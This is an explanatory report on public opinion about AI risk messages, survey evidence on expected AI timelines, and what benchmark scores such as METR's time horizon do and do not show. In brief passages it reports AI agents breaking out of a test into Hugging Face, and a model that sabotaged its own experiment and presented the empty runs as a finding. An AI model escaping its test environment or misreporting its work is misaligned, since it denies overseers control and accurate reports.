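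*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that favours regulating AI. In the survey, 70% of voters wanted to hold a company liable if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted the same if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant.

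The people behind the message test work in advocacy. Trippenbach and Scala belong to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for safer AI, and their co-authors come from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so the result did not favor their own message. But it supports the strategy the foundation already preferred. In July 2025, three months before the test, its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) said that people thought AI would make their lives worse and that five groups were ready to act.

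That announcement drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than were concerned about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about a child having a romantic relationship with an AI and 52% about a child having a friendship with one. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. In a follow-up with the foundation, Futurion (2026) found that Swedes were even more negative, especially about disinformation and unemployment.

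The foundation also sorted respondents into twenty groups by their attitudes and identified the groups most likely to take part in politics. People in one of these groups, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI a lot and trust it with their finances, but worry far more than average about their jobs.

### Why extinction messages did badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the failure of extinction messages, but say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Their test compared themes and did not vary the features that the explanations rely on.

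The first explanation comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that people reminded of death protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the message. This fits existential risk ranking last, but not the rest of the ranking. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they ranked above messages about inequality. Messages about children did very well, even though people discussing that theme in the foundation's focus groups kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots.

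Second, most people greatly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger after ten years. Warnings about AI that speeds up its own improvement may therefore sound like fiction. This explanation is plausible for a long scenario with dates and growth curves, but less so for a one-sentence message, which people can understand without working out a growth rate.

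Third, people remember information better when they can connect it with themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. One objection is that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion although no viewer had experienced such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War.

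Two experiments on other subjects bear on this third explanation. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people use to write a story about their own life under a different policy, such as one on science funding or satellite security. Compared with reading a prepared text, writing the story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. Attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding.

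In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter from their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. Both also made a good outcome seem less likely.

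A simpler explanation is that many people find the danger implausible. Engagious, a message-testing firm, found this in the summer of 2026 in dial tests, where groups of conservatives and liberals registered their reactions as they listened to a script. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script asked people to worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard about the incident, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer struck them as scaremongering.

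Engagious changed other lines between the two rounds, including an admission that the risk sounded like something from Hollywood. It did not assign people at random to the two scripts, so the July and August audiences may also have differed. Its finding still fits the nuclear-era idea that a small accident can alarm people because they see it as a warning.

### Worry and willingness to act

Extinction messages can make a catastrophe seem more possible, but it is much less clear that they lead anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, but did not count petitions or calls. Jobs was the winning theme, and people in their focus groups cared a great deal about it, but they rarely connected it with politics and saw retraining as their own responsibility. The message people find most compelling may therefore not be the one that leads them to act. Hoes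 and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI among the 19 outcomes in their experiments, but their article deals with capability, likelihood and impact.

Toscano and Stone came closer to measuring political behaviour. They told each voter about one congressional candidate, with the party and the position on AI chosen at random, and asked whether the position made the voter more or less likely to support that candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. People often misjudge what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating the answers with caution. They did not include a candidate who campaigned on extinction, so the result cannot show whether that message would win more votes than liability for harm to children.

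People may support rules to prevent extinction without believing that it is likely. In July, Engagious' participants favoured all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for companies to turn off an AI in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to regulation in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the measures. Making these people more afraid would add little support, so a campaign would have to raise the issue's salience. Among the voters Jain studied, even believing that extinction was likely rarely did this.

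Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to start with jobs and children and to ask for laws that also cover larger dangers. After a teenager's suicide, for instance, a government might require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits and accept liability for harm. These rules would also apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy security came together as "the environment". They admit that this might not happen, and that a campaign about children could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

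## Telling people when AI will arrive (2019–2026)

Some campaigners hope that people who were not alarmed by descriptions of AI's dangers will worry more, and demand protection sooner, if they learn that AI could do most jobs within a few years. The political scientist Baobao Zhang, who surveyed Americans with Dafoe in 2018, has run experiments on this idea. In the first set, participants learned that machines threatened jobs, and in a later set they also learned when this was expected to happen.

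### News that machines will take jobs

Zhang's 2019 paper describes three experiments in which learning about the threat from automation did not change Americans' politics. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept opposing immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that machines were the larger threat to jobs. Zhang wrote, in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that the information also did not "increase support for policies that will prepare workers for future technological disruptions". In one experiment, workers who read articles about the danger to jobs in general and to their own did not become more supportive of a larger welfare state or a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

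The information had corrected people's beliefs about the threat to American jobs. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) looked for the missing link between those beliefs and politics. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans from an online panel read a short newspaper-style story about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. Some versions attributed the layoffs to new machines and one gave no cause, so every reader was thinking about layoffs but only some about automation.

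Readers of the automation story became more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupation. They were more likely to think the firm's layoffs were justified, and their support for government help did not change. That support had little room to grow, because close to 75% of the people who read about layoffs with no stated cause already favoured retraining and financial help.

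In the 2021 review, Zhang reported that American workers expect machines to take many jobs but think their own are safe. The correlation between workers' forecasts and some economists' forecasts was as low as 0.11.

Information about automation does sometimes change minds. In an experiment by Lekalake and colleagues, covered in Zhang's review, a text about automation raised support for a basic income among low-skilled workers. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most people in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. Showing people scientific findings on the likely effects reduced these concerns, though the response depended on what people already believed.

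### Three dates for the same forecast

In March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text about "transformative AI", which said experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each of the three groups was given a different year for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

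*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, published in The Journal of Politics (abstract from UC Merced, 2025), reports that earlier predicted dates for AI's arrival generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three texts, readers were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than people who had read nothing, but they wanted the same policies.

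The experiment could have missed small differences in worry between people given different dates. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two such groups would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Comparing all of the roughly 1,830 people who read a text with the control group lowers that threshold to 0.13. An early date may add a little worry, but a large effect is unlikely.

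UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself about worry. According to one passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. According to another, only the 2060 text raised worry significantly. The first account conflicts with the abstract. The second is compatible with it, but would not show that a distant date worries people more than a near one, because one group can pass the threshold for statistical significance and another narrowly miss it when the two hardly differ.

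The press release also reports a result on expected job loss that is not in the abstract. People who read about rapid development predicted that automation might come slightly sooner.

### Why nearer dates were supposed to worry people more

Menon and Zhang drew on *construal level theory*, the idea that people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete ones. Distance can be in time or space, or between oneself and other people, and unlikely events also count as distant. A person who reads that AI will replace workers in 2060 might think about the future of work in general, while a person who reads that it will happen in 2026 might picture a meeting with the boss and next month's rent, and so worry more.

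That last step goes beyond the theory's central claim, which is about how abstractly people think, not how frightened they are. That claim also held up poorly in a recent test. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. To test distance in time, they repeated a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope, this time with 2,941 participants. The original effect was 0.92 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 82nd percentile. The new effect was 0.08, enough to move that person to about the 53rd.

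Physical distance and likelihood had almost no effect. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared when the researchers controlled for how positive each answer option sounded. If a nearer date barely makes people think more concretely, the 2026 text was unlikely to frighten anyone that way.

### The dates people already had in mind

An early forecast can make people expect AI sooner only if they previously expected it after the forecast date, and many Americans did not. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,232 US adults in late 2021 and another 2,268 in two waves between April and July 2023. The researchers describe the samples as nationally representative.

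In the 2023 survey run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit, the median respondent expected AI with "general intelligence" within two years. The median was five years for human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI (AI that can have good or bad experiences). One in five respondents thought that some AI was already sentient. Someone who gave the median answer on general intelligence in mid-2023 expected it by mid-2025, so Menon and Zhang's earliest date was slightly later than they expected and could have reassured them.

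The public also wanted to stop the technology it expected soon. In the 2023 surveys, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% a ban on sentient AI, while only 23% trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. The surveys do not show that expecting AI soon makes people want to ban it. Americans surveyed in 2018 had also expected highly capable machines within about ten years, and more of them supported developing such machines than opposed it.

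The 63% figure also depends on a blunt question. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, offered 2,000 US adults several conditions under which companies might build superhuman AI. About 64% wanted it either never built or built only once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, including 30% who chose "never". Many supporters of a ban might therefore accept the technology if it were proven safe. In the same survey, 67% expected superhuman AI to be built, and 23% thought that technical limits or the government would prevent it.

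People can give very different dates when asked about closely related technologies. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public gave a median probability of 50% that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050, decades later than the AIMS date for sentient AI.

Swedes were even more doubtful. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey that invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 answered online or on paper between June and October 2024. The survey asked whether AI would bring about each of six developments, and people who said yes then chose the period in which they expected it.

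| Development | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 16.4% | 3.7% | 59.7% |
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
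| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise these answers by placing human-level AI more than 20 years away, but only 5.4% of respondents chose that period. The typical person who expected it chose 11 to 15 years. Swedes appear to expect human-level AI in the distant future mainly because most respondents thought it would never happen. The question made "never" an easy answer, since everyone had to say whether it would happen before thinking about dates. Three in four people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

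The researchers also grouped respondents by their patterns of answers. Optimists, 47% of the sample, expected medical breakthroughs and mostly better living standards, and only 11% of them expected an uncontrollable superintelligence. Most of the ambivalent group (42%) also expected the breakthroughs, but 65% expected an uncontrollable superintelligence and 70% expected mass unemployment. The remaining 11% of the sample expected little change of any kind.

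People with more education were more likely to be optimists. Education and gender had no significant relationship with the dates people chose for superintelligence. Older Swedes tended to expect it sooner, and those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect it later, but both relationships were weak. These groups disagree more about whether AI will transform society than about when, so a forecast that gives only a date does not address their main disagreement.

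### Why the year made so little difference

Many readers may not have believed the early dates. The press release suggests that 2060 seemed more credible than an imminent disruption, but Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The Bryson Gillette survey offers some indirect evidence. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even after reading that many AI researchers thought this could happen within months or even weeks.

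It is also reasonable to doubt a single date, because expert forecasts vary widely with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting this event, so nobody can check how well their probabilities match reality.

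Random assignment changed the date that people read, but their own predictions hardly moved. Menon and Zhang therefore showed that a short text does little to change when people expect to lose their jobs. If people did not believe the texts, the experiment is weaker evidence about fear than it first appears, because it barely tested what would happen if someone really came to expect to lose their job in two years.

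Readers may also have been unsure what was being forecast. "Transformative AI" could mean a system that can do a nurse's work in a laboratory or one that has replaced nurses in a hospital, and years could pass between the two. People do not use such terms consistently. In the AIMS survey, the median dates for human-level AI and for superintelligence were the same. More Swedes expected a superintelligence beyond human control (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as people (28%), although a superintelligence might still be unable to do some physical jobs.

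A strict definition of AI can make the forecast date decades later. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares predictions by different groups, asked experts about AI that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median forecast for when most of its panel would agree that such AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

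It is also possible that people's worry has little to do with dates. The pooled result fits this explanation, since reading any forecast raised concern, whatever year it named. Someone aged 25 in 2024 will be 61 in 2060, so even the latest date probably falls within their career. Someone aged 60 in 2024 may have retired by 2030. A near date could therefore alarm some age groups and matter little to others, which would weaken the average effect.

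Ladreit's result suggests a related reason. If people assume that machines will replace someone else, an earlier forecast date means only that someone else will lose a job sooner. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask readers whether they believed the forecast and what they thought it meant, and compare readers' worry about their own jobs with their worry about the country.

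### What a text about jobs in March 2024 leaves open

Campaigners who publicise early dates can object that Menon and Zhang tested something much weaker than a campaign. People read one short text once, about job loss, which people can recover from, and Menon and Zhang did not ask about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made an existential catastrophe seem more possible, and an hour with Soares raised the estimates of many newcomers, but neither study isolated the effect of a date.

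By March 2024 the control group had also lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, so the experiment measured only what one more forecast added. If the earlier coverage had already produced most of the worry that forecasts can produce, a single text would have a small effect even if forecasts in general had a large one.

The objection is strong on extinction, but there is some evidence against it on repetition. Pew's measure of concern has stayed almost flat since 2023, while company heads and researchers kept publishing early dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and that of superforecasters,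 people with a record of accurate predictions, from 7.50 to 7.89. Over those nine months of news and forecasts, the specialists' views shifted more than the public's, though the question was about impact, and people can expect a larger impact without feeling more afraid.

The public also expected slower progress. The median member of the public expected AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2037 on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three-hour tasks. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

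Such experience may persuade people more than a forecast does. In March 2026, a slight majority told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and polls also show rising expectations of job loss. Readers today might find an early date easier to believe than readers did in March 2024. One contributor to *My main predictions on how the AI debate will go*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, speculates that the public could go from ignoring AI to panicking about it, and that the panic could lead governments to take control of the most advanced projects. If that happened, polls taken before the panic would be a poor guide to opinion after it.

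That is speculation, and people could also tire of repeated forecasts. They have reason to discount a new one if they remember a confident prediction that failed, or to take it seriously if a chatbot learned to do part of their job faster than they expected.

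## What benchmark scores show, and what people are worried about (2025–2026)

Forecasts of when AI will arrive rely heavily on test scores, and companies announce each new model with a page of them. A score measures something much narrower than what most people worry about, and for some worries a higher score is a reason for more concern.

### How researchers produce a score

To build a benchmark, researchers collect tasks, decide what counts as success and fix the conditions, such as which tools a system may use. Then they run every system on the same tasks and usually report the share each one completes. A short program can mark a mathematics problem that has one numerical answer. Work without a single right answer needs human judges, who cost much more.

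In 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark that tests AI on ordinary office work. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design tasks from 44 occupations. One task was to write a police firearms trainer's report on buying new rifles. Expert graders compared each model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. In a year, the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from about 10% to 35%.

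The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

Small details of the set-up can change a result a lot. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by putting a system in unfamiliar environments that it must explore to find out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets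 Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so either company could have claimed the lead by choosing which set-up to cite.

A system's safeguards can also lower its score, so a low score on a hacking test can mean either that the model is bad at hacking or that filters kept it from answering. Anthropic put filters on the earlier Claude Fable 5 that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters refused flagged prompts or passed them to a weaker model, which prevented several outside organisations from fully testing the system.

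Benchmark scores stop being informative at the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says these results reach the limit of what the tests can measure. More broadly, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark points, unlike a thermometer's degrees, may not all be the same size. A rise from 50% to 60% may take far more or far less improvement than a rise from 60% to 70%, so scores can rank systems without showing how much better one is than another.

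### METR's time horizon

METR tried to put scores on a more meaningful scale by using human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its time horizon in March of that year. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR calculates it:

1. METR writes tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software, such as "implement this function". The version that Nguyen and Fithian studied had 228.
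2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually about four to a task. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of tasks it had no usable times and took an expert's estimate instead.
3. Each model attempts each task several times without help, and the program records success or failure. The time the model takes does not count.
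4. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down smoothly from near-certain success to near-certain failure as tasks get longer.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In the original method, the curve for each model is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*). Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes in minutes, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

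Take an invented model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6.

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the invented model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 86% |
| 13 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 23% |

A headline could report this model's time horizon as about an hour, based on a 50% success rate, or as 13 minutes, based on an 80% success rate. A successor with double the 50% horizon, 128 minutes, would still complete only about 65% of hour-long tasks, compared with half for the first model.

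METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian give a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. In the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* put the doubling time at four months.

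### What the time horizon does not mean

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, complained that many people overstated the chart's precision and drew conclusions it could not support. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an AI can work unattended. When a model completes a five-hour task, it usually does so much faster than a person would. Employers also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon.

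The estimates are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa could not say whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimates apply mainly to software and research tasks. Horizons for mathematics were similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

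Another problem is that when a program can mark a task, companies can also train models on similar tasks, rewarding each success. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kind of task that benchmarks contain and less at work that is hard to mark. Kwa still stood by the long-run trend, which he considered more important than any one model's figure.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that even the trend is worthless. Most tasks had only about three successful human attempts, by people METR found mainly through its employees' contacts. METR paid them by the hour, so a slow worker could earn more than a quick one despite bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. If the testers were slow, the models look more capable than they are. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of the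 benchmark had public solutions, which a model could have seen in training. When METR split its tasks by "messiness", or how closely they resembled real work, no model scored above 30% on the messier half.

If all the human times were too long by the same factor, the growth rate would stay the same. Witkin answers that the error probably varies with length, because an expert may save much more time on a long task than on a short one. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous programmer on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used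 stronger testers on harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time too. The data are weakest for long tasks, as METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the chart shows both as tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

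The sharpest disagreement is over how well the benchmark reflects real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Some of that gap comes from differences in how task length is timed. Naam accepts that an expert can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would leave a gap of three or four times. The comparison also uses horizons inferred from another index rather than ones METR measured. But it is good evidence that "eight hours" on the chart should not be read as a working day at the office.

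In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, as Newsroom America reported, citing MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

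### The best scores and the same models at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the models' work by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

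The missing 35% may contain the hardest parts, so a score of 65% does not put the models 65% of the way to replacing anyone. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who missed the mistake would have been worse off than with no report. Epoch did remove one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could now usually do it acceptably on the first try.

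Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

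These results come from one small organisation that mostly does research, so they are weak evidence about a warehouse or a law firm. But they show that two systems with the same benchmark score can differ widely in usefulness. Hong and colleagues think this gap may help explain why AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its scores.

### Four worries and what a score adds

Work benchmarks bear most directly on worry about jobs. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would probably reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Among people with jobs, 30% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. A rising score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index is a reason for concern, since it shows that AI can do more of the work people are paid for, but it does not show what employers will do. A job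 includes many tasks, and GDPval gave models all the information they needed at the start, whereas people in many occupations learn what a client wants over months. A company might also use better tools to take on more work with the same staff.

For misuse, a capability score measures something close to what people fear. A system that does well on ExploitBench could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Whether it does depends on factors the score doesn't measure, including who can use the model, whether its filters hold up and how well the hospital has protected itself.

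Benchmarks are less useful for judging whether people will stay in control of AI. A system with a long time horizon can complete long tasks, an ability it would presumably need to escape human control. But a very capable model can still follow instructions, so researchers have to study its behaviour separately, including how it acts when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

The speed of progress also matters, because people need time to respond. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that scores on the company's internal index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw a significant risk of further acceleration. The same figure might worry some people and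 please others, such as investors.

People also worry about losing the ability to decide. Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans would not take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule, while 15% would. Americans also opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, by 51% to 36% overall and by 69% to 24% among the youngest adults. These questions did not specify how well the AI would do the job. A program could draw up better schedules than any manager and still leave workers with nobody to argue with. People who leave their decisions to a machine may also get worse at making them, and a test of the machine cannot detect that. If anything, a high score makes this worry more pressing, because employers have more reason to put a competent program in charge.

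### Why a better score can justify more worry

Suppose that a certain kind of harm can happen only if AI has a certain dangerous ability. The chance of the harm is then the chance that AI has the ability multiplied by the chance that harm follows if it does:

risk = P(capability) × P(harm, given capability)

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 0.2 chance that AI can help an amateur shut down a power grid, and a 0.1 chance that somebody will use it to do so if it can. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. New test results then convince this person that AI almost certainly has the ability, so the first number rises to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.1. The risk is now 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, more than four times as high. This person has learned something true about AI and is right to be more worried.

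For the risk to stay at 0.02, the chance of harm given the ability would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.022. Better filters, stronger defences or a new law might achieve that. But the chance could also rise, for instance if more capable systems were harder to supervise. Benchmark scores are mostly evidence about whether a system has the ability, so a company that responds to public concern with better scores does little to address the worry that the ability will lead to harm.

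The argument works only for harm that comes from AI succeeding. Some people fear that AI will fail, for example by missing a tumour or giving bad advice about a pension, and a better score on a relevant and realistic test gives them reason to worry less. The same improvement in a program that reads X-rays could reassure a patient about mistakes and alarm the radiologist, whose job now looks easier to automate. A general question about concern mixes these two fears.

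A score also matters less to people who already assumed that AI had the ability being tested. Surveys in the early 2020s showed that many Americans expected very capable AI within a few years, much sooner than most researchers did. If they already put the probability at 0.9, the latest results would hardly change it. That may be one reason concern stayed flat while scores rose steeply, though nobody has measured these probabilities. The calculation also leaves out factors such as dread and lack of consent, which affected people's views of nuclear power more than the expected number of deaths did.

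The calculation shows that a person can accept every benchmark result and still grow more worried without contradicting themselves. Surveys are needed to find out whether the public reasons this way.

### When people suppose that AI is better

In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whose information they would prefer to rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone.

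The combination of a human and AI was by far the most popular choice in every group. Among people with household incomes below $50,000, 20% wanted a human alone, compared with 8% of those with incomes above $200,000. Women were more likely than men to want a human alone (17% versus 10%). No more than 5% of any age or income group chose AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of the distrust found throughout the poll. He may be right, but someone with no objection to AI could also sensibly want both AI and a doctor. The question established that AI does better than a human, but left open whether the two together would do better still. Suppose, hypothetically, that the AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and the doctor misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated and the clinic follows up whatever either of them spots, it will miss only one tumour in 200,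 though it will have more false alarms. In practice, this advantage could disappear if doctors overrule a correct AI or stop looking carefully because they expect it to be right. Patients may also want someone who can explain the result and take responsibility for a mistake.

Very few people in the Quinnipiac poll would hand the decision over on accuracy alone, even in health care, where opinion is fairly balanced. There, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good and 43% expected the reverse. In education, the split was 64% to 27%. The poll cannot show how much the supposed proof of accuracy changed people's answers, because Quinnipiac did not ask a random half of its sample the same question without it.

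Gallup has asked Americans more directly how AI compares with people. In 2026 they still thought AI did worse at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, but their opinion of it had improved a little. The share who said AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and most of those answers moved to "about as well" rather than "better". Views on hiring recommendations did not change. The share calling AI better than people rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

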